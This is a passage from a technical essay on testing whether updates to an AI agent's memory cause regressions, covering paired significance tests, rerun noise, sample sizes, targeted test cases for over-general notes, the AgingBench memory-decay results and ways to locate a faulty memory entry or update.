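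With very few discordant pairs, the exact test can't reach the usual 5% threshold. Four losses and no wins, for example, give a p-value of 1/16, or 0.06. In *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013) consider the exact test too cautious and favour a "mid-*p*" version, which counts only half the probability of the observed result. This gives 0.03 for the four losses. A tester should choose between the versions before seeing the results.

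### Showing that nothing was lost

A p-value of 0.85 for a loss doesn't show that the update is safe. There was no evidence of a decline, but that could be because the test was too small to detect one. Medical researchers have often mistaken the lack of a significant difference for proof that treatments are equivalent. According to *Evaluating rural health outcomes*, a review of 88 reports that investigated or claimed equivalence between treatments found that 59 had claimed it only because a test for a difference wasn't significant.

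A non-inferiority test puts the burden of proof the other way round. The tester first chooses a margin *δ*, the largest loss that would still be acceptable. The test then assumes that the new version is worse by at least *δ*, and the data have to rule this out. With *w* wins and *ℓ* losses among *N* tasks, the change in the success rate and its approximate standard error are

*d* = (*w* − *ℓ*)/*N*

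SE = √[*w* + *ℓ* − (*w* − *ℓ*)²/*N*] / *N*

The new memory passes if the lower limit, *d* − 1.645 × SE, is above −*δ*. The shop's update has a *d* of 3 points and a standard error of 3.9, so its lower limit is about −3.4. The update passes if the margin *δ* is 5 points but fails if it is 3.

Failing this test doesn't prove a regression, because there may be too little data. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing agents for regressions, gives a verdict of pass, fail or inconclusive. It counts a drop as a regression only if the drop exceeds the margin. With a margin of 3 points, the shop's result is inconclusive, so the shop needs more attempts.

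The shop also needs a separate margin for each kind of enquiry it must keep handling well. If all six losses are among 20 telephone orders, the success rate on those orders has fallen by 30 points, even though the update as a whole passes with the 5-point margin.

Choosing the margin is partly a business decision, but medicine offers a starting point. *Study Design Considerations for the Evaluation of Pancreatic Enzyme Replacement Therapy (PERT)* describes guidance from the US drug regulator. Researchers make a cautious estimate of how much the existing treatment improves on a placebo, then set the margin so that the new treatment keeps a meaningful part of that benefit, typically at least half. For an agent, the no-memory baseline can serve as the placebo. If the old memory adds at least 10 points to the success rate, a margin of 5 points requires the new memory to keep at least half of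 that gain.

A 5-point margin may be too wide for an agent that updates its memory every week. If each update lost 4 points, every update would stay within the margin, but after five the agent would be 20 points worse. A tester can catch this by also comparing each new snapshot with a fixed older one.

Some attempts may have no result because a server failed. *Assessing non-inferiority for binary matched-pairs data with missing values* (Hengelbrock, Konietschke and colleagues, 2025) addresses missing results in paired yes-or-no outcomes. But if the agent crashed because of something in its memory, the tester should count the attempt as a failure, because excluding it would remove the evidence of harm.

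### How many tasks does an unchanged agent lose?

The McNemar test compares the number of wins with the number of losses, but it doesn't show how many of the six losses are real. To estimate that, a tester can run the old snapshot twice and count the tasks it solves the first time and fails the second. Nothing changes between the two runs of this identical-rerun control, so all of these apparent losses are due to chance.

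Even when a model only answers single questions, some answers that are right in one run are wrong in the next. When Kübler and colleagues repeated exactly the same test of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero, 1.3% of the answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Changing only the hardware or the software that ran the model raised the share to between 2.4% and 2.8%. They attribute the changed answers to rounding errors.

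Agents vary more, because an early difference can change the steps that follow. In Ye and colleagues' three runs on WebArena, an agent without memory solved 65.4% of the tasks at least once and 43.3% every time, so about 22% had mixed results. Any two of the three runs disagree, on average, on two thirds of those, or about 15% of all tasks, the same proportion as in the shop's example. Half of these disagreements are losses, about 7% of all tasks. Since the agent solved 54.8% of tasks on average, it would appear to lose about 13% of its solved tasks from one run to the next. The shop's loss of 8.6% could easily be chance too.

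Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran this control on a memory system called Recuris in *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses*. (The first author is not the Yu of *Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?*.) In Recuris, a language model examines failed attempts and proposes a change to the memory, and the harness accepts the change only if it passes a test on a small set of development tasks. Of 42 development tasks that the current memory had solved in every attempt, accepted updates broke 4 (9.5%). Rerunning an exact copy of the memory broke 25.9%.

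The second figure is less alarming than it sounds. The researchers normally made four attempts per task, so if a single failure counts as breaking a task, an agent that succeeds on 93% of attempts would break about a quarter of its tasks by chance. The accepted updates broke four tasks, but the agent still succeeded at least once on each.

The changed memory broke fewer tasks than an unchanged one, and Yu and colleagues conclude that accepted updates preserve existing abilities. Luck could also explain this result, because the test that accepted the updates used the same development tasks. If every proposed update were an exact copy of the current memory, the test would still reject copies that had bad luck on those tasks. The accepted copies would have had better luck than average, so they would show fewer losses than an ordinary rerun without being any better.

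The accepted updates may also have made the agent more reliable, since the memories they produced scored 9 to 17 points above the starting memory on 86 held-out tasks. The 9.5% doesn't distinguish greater reliability from luck. Rerunning the accepted memories on the same tasks would separate the two, because the new attempts couldn't have influenced which updates were accepted.

The reported p-value of 0.013 for the difference is also probably too small. The calculation treats 25.9% as an exact rate, but it is an estimate from a limited number of reruns. If it came from 7 tasks out of 27, for example, allowing for that uncertainty would give a one-sided p-value of about 0.07. The 42 tasks also aren't all independent evidence. No development set had more than 15 tasks, so the total apparently combines several updates and counts some tasks more than once.

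The control on held-out tasks doesn't have the selection problem. Yu and colleagues ran the same memory on the 86 tasks twice, three days apart, with four attempts at each task. The two average scores were identical, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference was −7.0 to +7.3 points. They calculated the interval with a bootstrap, drawing 86 tasks at random from the 86 with repeats allowed, calculating the difference between the two runs, and repeating this 10,000 times. They kept each task's attempts together in the draw because those attempts share the same goal and environment.

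### Lists of tasks the agent has solved

A regression test that checks whether the agent can still solve tasks it solved before has the same bias as the experiment with 19 ARC-AGI puzzles. Suppose the test contains 50 tasks that the agent solved once, and the agent has an 80% chance of solving each one on any attempt. An unchanged agent will fail about ten of them on average when the test is run.

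The bias arises because the list includes tasks on which the agent was lucky and leaves out those on which it was unlucky. If *pᵢ* is the agent's chance of solving task *i*, the share of listed tasks that an unchanged agent will fail on a rerun is, on average,

Σ *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) / Σ *pᵢ*

A task the agent always solves adds nothing to the numerator. The problem comes from tasks it solves only sometimes, which can make up much of a list. In one of Bjarnason and colleagues' configurations, the open model DeepSWE solved 34.4% of software problems per attempt on average, but only 15.5% in all of five attempts. If a tester listed the problems DeepSWE solved in one run and then ran it four more times, it would solve only 45% of them in all four reruns (15.5/34.4). For Devstral 2, a stronger model in a different harness, the figure would be 77%.

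Requiring several successes before adding a task to the list reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. An agent with an 80% chance of solving a task will solve it three times in a row about half the time, and will still fail one in five later attempts on average.

The remedy is to discard the results that produced the list and run both snapshots on it again as a fresh baseline. This gives the old memory the same opportunity to fail as the new one. Suppose the shop lists the 70 enquiries that the old memory solved. In the fresh runs, the old memory solves 64 of them and the new one solves 55, with 3 wins and 12 losses for the new memory. The new memory fails 15 of the 70 enquiries and the old one fails 6, so only the difference of 9 suggests a regression. The p-value for 12 or more losses among the 15 enquiries where the results differ is 0.018.

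The choice of baseline can greatly change the apparent size of a regression. On the 33 puzzles in Zhang and colleagues' larger experiment, GPT-5.4 scored about three points lower with the memory after one pass than it did on average without memory. If the baseline were 100%, the drop would seem to be 45 points.

### How many tasks are enough?

The calculation is easiest when outcomes are repeatable, so that an unchanged agent always gets the same result. Every new failure is then a real loss. If an update breaks a share *r* of the solved tasks, the chance that a random sample of *n* contains no broken task is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest loss rate that is still plausible after a test with no losses:

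*r* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

With 60 tasks, this is 4.9%. A useful shortcut is 3/*n*, so excluding a loss rate of 1% takes about 300 tasks.

Ding and colleagues faced this limit in a second experiment. They took solutions that the benchmark SWE-bench Pro had accepted as correct and graded them again with the network switched off, to test whether the grader would now reject at least 3% of them. It rejected none of the 281 they could evaluate. But the grading conditions had not changed for 222 of these, so those could not have shown a loss. For the 59 whose conditions did change, the upper limit on the rejection rate is 4.95%. Ruling out a 3% rate would have taken 99 such solutions with no rejections.

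The 59 solutions also came from only 25 programming tasks. Solutions to the same task may fail for the same reason, so they may not be 59 independent pieces of evidence. Counting by task, up to 11.3% of tasks could have a rejection. Both points apply to memory tests. Ten versions of the same telephone order provide less evidence than ten different enquiries, and a task provides little evidence about an update that doesn't change the text the agent sees during that task.

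Real agents are noisier, so real losses have to stand out from chance ones. Let *F* be the share of tasks that only one snapshot solves. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of *δ* at the 5% level with one attempt per snapshot, a tester needs roughly

*N* = 6.2 × *F*/*δ*²

tasks, which follows from Kübler and colleagues' formula for the power of the test.

| Share of discordant tasks | To detect a 10-point drop | 5-point drop | 3-point drop |
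|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 tasks | 250 | 690 |
| 15% | 90 | 370 | 1,030 |
| 30% | 190 | 740 | 2,060 |

The 100 enquiries in the shop's test could therefore detect a drop of about 10 points, but would usually miss one of 5.

Repeated attempts reduce the noise within each task. If chance causes nearly all the disagreement, four attempts at each of about 90 tasks do about as well as one attempt at each of 370. This helps when tasks are hard to write, but it saves no computing. Some benchmarks need both more tasks and more attempts. In the Recuris control, 86 tasks with four attempts each still left an uncertainty of ±7 points. Four times as many attempts per task would halve that uncertainty if the memory were unchanged. When an update helps some tasks and harms others, more attempts measure the effects on those tasks more precisely, but more tasks are needed to show how typical those tasks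 are.

*AgentAssay* claims to cut the cost of such tests by a factor of 5 to 20, partly by comparing how the agent behaves as well as whether it succeeds, and by deciding during the test whether more attempts are needed. Stopping early requires a statistical test designed for it. A tester who checks an ordinary p-value after every attempt and stops as soon as it drops below 0.05 will too often mistake chance for a regression.

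Leaving out tasks whose results never change also saves money. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B ten times on 12,032 exam questions and found that 5,604 always gave the same result. They recommend dropping such questions, since they don't affect the test anyway. But in their trial, a shortened set missed about 14% of the changed answers in one compressed model and 11% in another. Compression disturbs a model slightly everywhere, so the answers it changes tend to be the uncertain ones. The risk is greater with memory, because a single bad note can break a kind of task that the agent has always solved, like the shop's telephone orders.

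### Testing many kinds of task

Testing each kind of task separately can reveal a loss that the average hides, but it also makes false alarms more likely. If a tester checks 20 kinds of task at the 5% level and nothing has changed, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 64%. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. With one kind of task, five losses and no wins are significant. With five kinds, a single kind needs seven losses and no wins to be significant, and with 20 kinds it needs nine.

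This correction can be stricter than necessary. Suppose the shop's 100 enquiries fall into five kinds, with all six losses among the telephone orders and two or three wins in each of the other four kinds. A test of all the enquiries together detects no regression, with a p-value of 0.85. Testing the telephone orders alone gives a p-value of 0.016, which is still above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.01.

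Kübler and colleagues propose a "max drop" test for this situation. It divides each group's loss by the chance variation expected in that group and takes the largest result. It then replaces every discordant pair with a coin toss, thousands of times, and counts how often the worst group does at least as badly as the one observed. In the shop's example, a group with only two or three discordant pairs cannot do as badly on this measure as a group with six losses out of six. Only the telephone orders can match that result by chance, so the p-value stays at 0.016 and the loss is significant.

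They also use Fisher's method, which combines the groups' p-values into the statistic −2 Σ ln *pᵢ*, where *pᵢ* is the p-value of group *i*. It is a compromise between pooling everything and looking only at the worst group. The choice of test mattered for one compressed version of Llama, whose overall accuracy fell by just 0.11 points. The pooled test found no significant drop (p = 0.21), but the max drop test gave p = 0.014 and Fisher's method gave p = 0.013. The max drop test and Fisher's method both depend on how the tester divides the tasks into groups, so the groups have to be fixed in advance.

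To find out which individual tasks an update broke, a tester needs many attempts at each. If an agent solves a task in all five attempts with its old memory and in none of five with the new one, Fisher's exact test, which compares two success rates, gives a one-sided p-value of 1/252, or 0.004. That is convincing if only one task was tested, but not if the task is the worst of 60, where the Bonferroni threshold is 0.0008. Meeting that threshold would take seven attempts with each memory, even if the agent always succeeded with the old one and always failed with the new one.

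Testing in two stages takes fewer attempts. The shop can first run both snapshots once on all 100 enquiries, then make five new attempts with each snapshot on the six that the new memory seems to have broken. This adds only 60 attempts. With six tasks in the second stage, the threshold is 0.008, so a drop from five successes to none is enough. The shop uses the first results only to choose which tasks to retest, so they don't bias the second stage. However, if the agent's chance of success on a task has dropped from 100% to 50%, the first stage will miss the regression half the time, because the agent will still succeed on its single attempt.

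### Choosing the best of many updates

Chance can also make a memory look better than it is. Suppose the harness produces 20 candidate updates, none of which changes the agent's chance of success on any enquiry. The shop runs each once on its 100 enquiries and keeps the one with the highest score. If two runs of an unchanged agent disagree on 15% of the enquiries, a single score has a standard deviation of about 2.7 points. The best of 20 such scores will be, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the true value, so the chosen update will seem to have improved the score by about 5 points.

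When the best of several candidates is chosen by its test score, that score is too high on average, even if every individual test is unbiased. Each observed score is the true success rate plus an error, and choosing the highest score favours candidates with large positive errors. Wang and colleagues' *SAGE* paper calls this the optimizer's curse, a term it takes from the decision theorists Smith and Winkler. The same bias arises when choosing among repeated runs of one agent, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns against picking the best run after looking at the results. A significant p-value for the winner doesn't solve the problem. The exact test in *SAGE* limits false acceptances for a single comparison, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't control the error over a whole series of updates tested on the same tasks.

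The winner's curse can also make later updates look like regressions. If the shop stores the winner's inflated score and compares next week's memory with it, an equally good memory will seem to have lost 5 points. Making new attempts with both snapshots removes this error, but a memory may still score higher because it happens to suit these 100 enquiries. The shop should therefore estimate the winner's real gain on enquiries that weren't used to choose it.

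## Which tests reveal a harmful memory change and show its cause?

A paired test can only detect a regression on the kinds of task it includes. If an update breaks a kind of enquiry that makes up 1% of the shop's work, a random sample of 100 enquiries has a 37% chance of containing none of that kind, and rerunning the same sample won't reveal the problem. A tester also needs cases chosen to cover the ways a note can go wrong.

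### Four kinds of test case

Tang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Agents Remember?*, began with a diagnostic study of unrestricted notes. After each task, an agent summed up the episode in a free-form lesson, such as a rule or a reminder, and the researchers added the lesson to its memory. They then compared the agent with and without the lesson on four groups of cases:

- Source replay is the original task, plus small variations with the same solution.
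- Near transfer consists of tasks with the same underlying pattern but different wording, names or context. The lesson should help here.
- Boundary contrast consists of tasks that look similar but to which the lesson doesn't apply.
- Archived success consists of tasks the agent has solved before.

The effect of a lesson *u* on a group *C* is the average change in score,

Δ(*C*) = (1/|*C*|) Σ [*J*(*M* + *u*, *x*) − *J*(*M*, *x*)]

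where *J*(*M*, *x*) is the agent's score on task *x* with memory *M*, from 0 to 1. A negative value on boundary or archived tasks counts as harm.

Many lessons helped on near-transfer tasks but did harm on boundary tasks. Broad lessons without stated conditions did more harm than specific ones, both on boundary tasks and on tasks the agent had solved before. Errors built up as the agent added lessons, especially when it kept every lesson that improved the original task. Some harmful lessons contained a sound rule, and narrowing the conditions for applying it could preserve much of the benefit.

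The experiments that follow the study give figures for these findings, which its text does not. They test a method that accepts an update only if it passes cases of these kinds. In one run, the method considered 380 updates and accepted 104. It rejected another 101 that had raised scores on the target tasks by at least three points. On average, those 101 failed 22.8% of the cases meant to expose overgeneralisation and lowered scores on solved tasks by 4.9 points. Both averages are high partly because the method rejected updates for failing these cases. The number of rejected updates is more informative, because a test that used only similar tasks would have accepted these 101 as well, almost as many as the 104 that the method accepted.

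Tang and colleagues also removed one group of cases at a time from the acceptance test.

| Cases used | Gain on target tasks | Failures on overgeneralisation cases | Loss on solved tasks | Accepted updates that did harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All groups | 12.9% | 5.0% | 1.3% | 3.6% |
| Without transfer cases | 9.8% | 11.9% | 3.1% | 8.2% |
| Without overgeneralisation cases | 11.7% | 18.6% | 4.1% | 10.6% |
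| Without solved tasks | 12.2% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.1% |

Each group mattered most for the problem it was meant to detect. Leaving out the transfer cases reduced the benefit most, leaving out the overgeneralisation cases caused the most overgeneralisation failures, and leaving out the solved tasks caused the largest loss on those tasks.

### A small suite for one note

Suppose a customer tells the shop's agent that her $12 mug arrived broken. The agent asks her to send back the pieces before it refunds her. The owner corrects the agent, because the shop lets customers keep damaged items worth less than $20. The agent writes a note about the correction, and the shop tests the note with four enquiries.

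| Kind of case | Enquiry | Correct outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A $12 mug arrived broken | Refund, no return |
| Transfer | A $9 bottle of shampoo leaked in the parcel | Refund, no return |
| Look-alike | A $400 coffee machine arrived cracked | Return, then refund |
| Solved earlier | A $15 scarf is fine, but the customer dislikes the colour | Return, then refund |

The agent might have written the note in several ways.

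| Note | Mug | Shampoo | Coffee machine | Scarf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "Refund broken mugs without a return." | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| "Refund damaged items without a return." | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| "Refund items under $20 without a return." | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| "Refund damaged items under $20 without a return." | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

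The agent passes the original enquiry with any of the four notes, but only the last note is right. The shampoo test reveals a note that is too narrow, the coffee machine test one that lacks a price limit, and the scarf test one that spoils something the agent already did well. If the agent fails the mug test with the correct note in memory, it either isn't retrieving the note or isn't following it.

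The set of solved tasks should also include some unrelated to refunds, because a new note can displace an older one from the retrieval results.

The look-alike cases are the hardest to write, because the episode with the mug contains no information about coffee machines. Someone who knows the shop's rule has to supply the price limit. One can then change a single condition at a time, using items worth $19 and $21, or damage that the customer caused. Tang and colleagues similarly chose tasks that barely met or barely missed a note's conditions, and tasks that resembled the original but needed a different response. With about eight cases per update, these exposed roughly twice as many harmful updates as random cases did.

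Four enquiries illustrate the idea, but a real decision needs more. Tang and colleagues used 8 transfer cases, 16 overgeneralisation cases and 16 solved tasks per update by default. Even if an agent passes all 16 cases, its true failure rate could still be as high as 17%.

The shop should grade these cases by checking its test database for a refund and a return label, since an agent may promise a refund and never issue it. When Tang and colleagues replaced such checks with a language model's judgement, the share of accepted updates that did harm rose from 3.6% to 9.4%.

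One of their examples resembles the refund note. An agent had learned to edit the existing calendar event whenever a request mentions "reschedule". The rule raised scores on target tasks by 10.4 points but failed 3 of 16 overgeneralisation cases, such as requests to create a second event or change only a reminder. The researchers then limited the rule to requests to change an event's time when exactly one event matches. The narrower rule failed none of 16 cases and still raised scores by 7.6 points.

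### Keeping the cases valid

Test cases can leak into memory, and the agent may then pass because its memory contains the answer. This can happen when a real customer sends the same enquiry, when a consolidation job receives test transcripts, or when a developer rewords a note until a particular case passes. The task that produced the note has this problem from the start, so it shouldn't count towards the score. Tang and colleagues' statistical guarantee holds only if the final cases played no part in writing or narrowing the update.

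To detect leaks, the shop can search the memory for names, order numbers and amounts from its test cases. Yu and colleagues, who developed the memory system Recuris, audited 93 skills that agents had learned while retrying single tasks and found no task-specific values in them. But a skill can give away a solution without containing such values. The shop can check for this by writing new versions of old cases with different details. If the agent does clearly better on the old versions, the old cases have probably leaked.

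Test cases also go out of date. If the shop raises its limit to $30, customers no longer have to return a damaged $25 vase, and a case written under the old limit will mark the correct behaviour as a failure. Using that case as an acceptance test would block a correct update. Each case should record which rule it depends on, so that the shop can find the affected cases when a rule changes. A case that suddenly fails with both the old and the new memory may be out of date, because the memory update can't explain both failures.

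Sometimes the agent's behaviour should change because a customer's preference has changed. Suppose a customer used to want refunds on her card and now wants store credit. The old test case needs a new expected outcome, and the shop needs a second case to check that her delivery address, which hasn't changed, is still correct. A third can check that other customers still get refunds on their cards. The AgingBench benchmark in *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) pairs questions about changed facts with questions of the same form about facts that never changed. It computes the correct answer from the latest value before each test, which keeps the cases up to date.

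The test suite should always include rare tasks whose failures are costly. If one enquiry in 2,000 concerns a dangerous product, a random sample of 100 will include one only about 5% of the time. Suppose an update lowers the success rate on these enquiries by 50 points and each failure costs $10,000. The expected loss is $2.50 per enquiry the shop receives. If the success rate instead fell by 5 points on a type of enquiry that makes up a fifth of the total, and each failure cost $20, the expected loss would be only 20 cents per enquiry. Yet this smaller loss would lower the overall success rate by one point, while the larger one would lower it by only 0.025 points, too little to notice.

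### Fluent answers from a failing memory

AgingBench measures how well an agent's memory holds up over long use. The current version has six scenarios: research, personal planning, a company knowledge base, software planning, a notebook, and a mix of travel, shopping and email. Zhu and colleagues tested ten memory systems and six models in more than 400 runs of 50 to 200 sessions each.

In the main experiments, a program plants facts in 50 sessions of dialogue and tests the agent at ten checkpoints, from session 8 to session 50. The agent can read its memory during a test but can't change it. Some questions ask for a single fact or for the current value of a fact that has changed. Others require the agent to follow a chain of facts or count items. A fixed rule compares the answers with a key, so no language model has to judge them.

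The benchmark separates four kinds of loss. Facts can disappear when the agent writes or rewrites its memory. Facts can remain in memory but become harder to find among similar ones. The agent can give an outdated value for a fact that has changed. Finally, facts can disappear after maintenance, which the researchers tested by replacing the model that manages the memory at session 30 and comparing the result with a run without the replacement. These are some of the results with the model gpt-6-luna:

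| Memory system | Facts missing from memory | Drop in accuracy on facts still stored | Outdated answers on changed facts | Extra facts lost after replacing the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG (searches the raw dialogue) | 0% | 37 points | 54% | 0 points |
| Summarize | 56% | 21 points | 13% | 24 points |
| Consolidating | 97% | 17 points | 4% | −1 point |
| Self-managed notes | 9% | 3 points | 6% | 18 points |
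| SimpleMem | 0% | 11 points | 9% | 0 points |

Tests of changed facts also need unchanged facts, because an agent that has forgotten both the old and new values can't give an outdated answer. The consolidating memory rarely returned an outdated value, but almost all the tested facts were missing from its store.

Zhu and colleagues' figures support their conclusion that no system is best on all four measures, but the trade-off is not always large. With Claude Haiku 5.5, both self-managed notes and SimpleMem lost no more than six points on any measure.

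A newer model didn't always keep more facts. The consolidating memory lost 30% of them with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 88% with Haiku 5.5. When the researchers replaced the model during a run, retention in most of the memory systems that rewrite their stored content moved towards the level the new model reached on its own. Testers should therefore treat a new consolidation model as a change to the memory system, even if the model that answers customers stays the same.

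Some of these losses are hard to notice in the agent's replies. The naive RAG system kept the whole dialogue, and the facts in this test never changed, but GPT-4o-mini still became less accurate as similar entries accumulated. It rarely declined to answer and increasingly gave a value that belonged to someone else. In the shop's case, the agent would give a polite, complete reply with another customer's delivery date. It would still pass a test of whether it follows the right procedure and answers in the right form. Zhu and colleagues treat this pattern as indicative because the benchmark's prompt asked for the value only, which discourages a model from declining to answer.

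AgingBench also hid the same questions inside tasks. For example, a task might ask for an email to "my gym" instead of asking for the gym's name. Accuracy fell across the memory systems and scenarios tested. Most failed replies looked complete but left out the value, contained a placeholder or used the wrong value. Only a minority asked the user for the value. A test suite should therefore check exact names, dates and amounts in the finished work. AgingBench tests facts, so it doesn't show whether learned procedures decay in the same way.

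### Did writing, retrieval or use fail?

An agent may give the wrong delivery date because it never stored the right one, stored it but failed to retrieve it, or retrieved it but chose a different date. Zhu and colleagues distinguish these failures by asking the same questions at the same checkpoints under three conditions.

| Condition | What the model receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Whatever the agent's own search finds in its own memory | *A*₁ |
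| Perfect retrieval | The relevant entries from the agent's own memory | *A*₂ |
| Original evidence | The relevant passages of the original dialogue | *A*₃ |

The perfect retrieval and original evidence conditions also supply the competing values, without marking which one is correct, so the model still has to choose. The differences in accuracy give three error rates:

Use error = 1 − *A*₃

Writing error = *A*₃ − *A*₂

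Retrieval error = *A*₂ − *A*₁

The retrieval, writing and use errors add up to 1 − *A*₁, the agent's total error. Suppose the shop's agent answers 55% of questions correctly in normal use, 75% with perfect retrieval and 95% with the original evidence. Of its 45 points of error, 20 come from retrieval, 20 from writing and 5 from use. Improving the search could therefore raise accuracy by at most about 20 points.

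Some systems put the whole memory in the prompt without a search step. For these, Zhu and colleagues compare normal use with the original evidence and check whether the correct value is anywhere in the memory text. They count an error as a writing error if the value is missing, and as a reading error if it's there but the model missed it.

The method points to a stage worth repairing, but Zhu and colleagues don't claim that it separates the causes exactly. For example, an entry may contain the right value but be worded so badly that the model can't use it, and the method counts this as a writing error. Knowing the stage still helps in choosing a repair. A stronger model made much less difference to naive RAG than to an agent with the full history, because a model can't answer from passages that the search doesn't return.

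### Swapping whole memories

A tester can use similar substitutions to investigate a regression. Suppose the shop's success rate on telephone orders falls from 90% to 30% after a weekend's memory consolidation. The shop then tries other memories while keeping everything else the same.

| Memory | Success on telephone orders | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| New snapshot | 30% | The regression is still there |
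| Old snapshot | 90% | The change to the memory caused it |
| Empty | 55% | The new memory contains something harmful |
| Raw episodes behind the notes | 85% | The episodes were good enough, and the rewriting did the damage |

If the old snapshot also scored 30%, the shop should instead look for a change in the model, the harness or its own order system. Restoring old notes wouldn't have fixed SEAGym's collapse, for instance, because that fault was in the harness code. If the agent scored 30% with an empty memory, the new memory would be no worse than none, and it would probably have lost a useful note.

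The raw episodes may take up much more of the context than the notes did, and the extra text can lower the score by itself. The shop should therefore use only the episodes that the affected notes came from, which is possible only if it has kept those episodes and recorded which notes came from them.

### What a log can show

The next step is to find which part of the memory is responsible, and a good log can narrow the search. To measure how much a log helps, Yu and colleagues deliberately broke one part of a working Recuris memory: a skill, the specification for tracking a task's progress, or the rule that decides when the agent receives a skill. The same judge then had to name the broken part each time. Because they had planted each fault, the researchers could check the judge's answers.

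The judge saw the outcome alone, the ordinary transcript, or a structured trace. For every step, the trace recorded the task's state, the skills the agent had received, its action and the result. It also recorded each proposed change to the task's state and whether the system accepted it. With nine faults of each kind and two verdicts per fault, the judge gave 54 verdicts for each type of evidence.

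| Evidence | Skill faults identified | Progress-tracking faults | Skill-delivery faults | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome alone | 0.0% | 38.9% | 0.0% | 13.0% |
| Transcript | 61.1% | 50.0% | 0.0% | 37.0% |
| Structured trace | 72.2% | 83.3% | 38.9% | 64.8% |

The structured trace is more fairly compared with the transcript than with the outcome alone, since most developers already have transcripts. The judge gave 20 correct verdicts out of 54 with the transcript and 35 (64.8%) with the structured trace. The paper emphasises the difference between 64.8% and the 13.0% scored with the outcome alone, which makes the trace look better than it is, because a judge that always named the same part would score 33.3%. There were only 27 different faults, so the exact size of the improvement over the transcript is uncertain.

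The trace helped most with faults that can't be seen in a transcript. If the harness fails to supply a skill, the skill is missing from the transcript, and the judge never identified such a fault without the trace. This also happened by accident in one of the Recuris learning runs. The agent solved 54.1% of the held-out tasks with the starting memory, 64.8% after the second round of updates, and 57.9% after the fourth. The drop looked as if the new updates had stopped helping. But the trace showed that after the fourth round the agent hadn't received the memory on any of the 86 tasks, whereas after the second round it had received the memory an average of 18.5 times per attempt, so the entries themselves may have been fine.

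Real faults are probably harder to locate than planted ones, because more than one part may be involved. The experiment also left out faults in Recuris's checks on progress, because removing those checks did not change the success rate. Finding the faulty entry within a part is harder than finding the part. In earlier research on logs from groups of agents, cited by Yu and colleagues, automated methods identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time but the decisive step only 14.2% of the time.

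### Finding the entry or the update

To test a single entry, the shop can delete it from a copy of the snapshot and run the telephone orders again. If the success rate recovers, the entry contributed to the regression. Testing 40 entries with 15 attempts each takes 600 attempts. With so many comparisons, a few deletions may raise the success rate by chance, so the shop should use new attempts to retest any entry whose deletion seemed to help. It can avoid much of this work by starting with the entries that the agent retrieved in failed attempts, which the log records.

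If the harness always retrieves five entries, deleting the suspect entry brings in another one, which may be what restores the success rate. The shop can check this by letting the harness retrieve entries as usual and then blanking out the suspect entry's text before the model receives it.

If the shop has kept a snapshot after every update, it can search the history by halves instead, as software developers do to find the change that broke a program. Suppose that there have been 64 updates since the agent last handled telephone orders well. The shop proceeds as follows:

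1. Test the snapshot after update 32.
2. If the agent still does well, the fault came later, so test the snapshot after update 48. If it does badly, test the one after update 16.
3. Continue halving the remaining range until a good snapshot and a bad one are next to each other.

This takes only six tests, but each must give the right answer, because one mistake sends the rest of the search into the wrong half. Suppose the success rate is 90% before the fault and 30% after it. If the shop makes five attempts per test and calls a snapshot good when at least three succeed, it will accept 16% of bad snapshots. With 15 attempts and a threshold of ten successes, the chance of accepting a bad snapshot or rejecting a good one is less than 0.4% in each case. The whole search then takes 90 attempts.

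The result is an update, which may contain many edits. If a model rewrote the whole document, the shop may have to restore one passage at a time to find the harmful edit.

### When entries interact

Both searches work best when one entry causes the failure by itself. Suppose that the shop's memory contains these two notes:

- "Look up orders by email address."
- "If a search finds no order, tell the customer that there isn't one."

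Two notes in memory can together cause a failure that neither causes alone. Suppose a customer asks about an order he placed by telephone. With only the first note, the agent searches by email address, finds nothing, then searches by the customer's name and finds the order. With only the second, it searches by name and finds the order immediately. With both, it tells the customer that he has no order. Deleting either note restores the success rate, so a test that deletes one entry at a time makes each note look like the whole cause. Searching the memory's history for the change that introduced the failure identifies whichever note was added later, even though the earlier one may be the worse advice.

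Duplicates have the opposite effect. If the memory also contains "Always find orders by email", deleting either version changes nothing because the other remains, so both appear harmless. A search of the history can still find the update that first introduced the advice, but deleting that entry alone from the current memory won't solve the problem.

A history search also works reliably only if the agent did well up to a certain update and badly after it. If update 10 broke telephone orders, update 40 repaired them and update 50 broke them again, the search will end at update 10, even though update 50 caused the current failure. If several updates each lower the score by a few points, the search may not find a clear turning point.

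To find interactions between entries, the shop can delete entries in groups, or start from the old snapshot and add the new entries in groups until the failure returns. Testing every pair isn't practical, since 40 entries form 780 pairs, but the log shows which entries the agent received together in failed attempts. Deleting the cause may not be enough, because the agent may have written other notes based on it, such as that a certain customer has never ordered anything. In that case, it's safer to restore the snapshot from before the faulty update and repeat the later learning from the raw episodes.

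Recuris shows that deletions can be hard to interpret. Across eight accepted updates, its memories gained 51 skills and lost none, and 17 pairs of near-duplicates remained. Yu and colleagues rebuilt one memory in three versions, one without its five procedure skills, one without its two other skills, and one without only its largest skill. The success rate changed by −2.3 to +1.7 points, which is within the noise. They conclude that the skills are redundant, so the remaining ones make up for those removed.

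Alternatively, the skills may have contributed little. In a separate experiment, Recuris solved 82.0% of retail tasks with only its record of progress and 83.6% when it also had the skills, a difference that could be chance. Removing every skill at once from the rebuilt memory, while keeping its record of progress, would help decide between the two explanations. If the skills were making up for one another's removal, the success rate should fall only when all of them are gone.

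## Does testing each memory update before accepting it prevent regressions?

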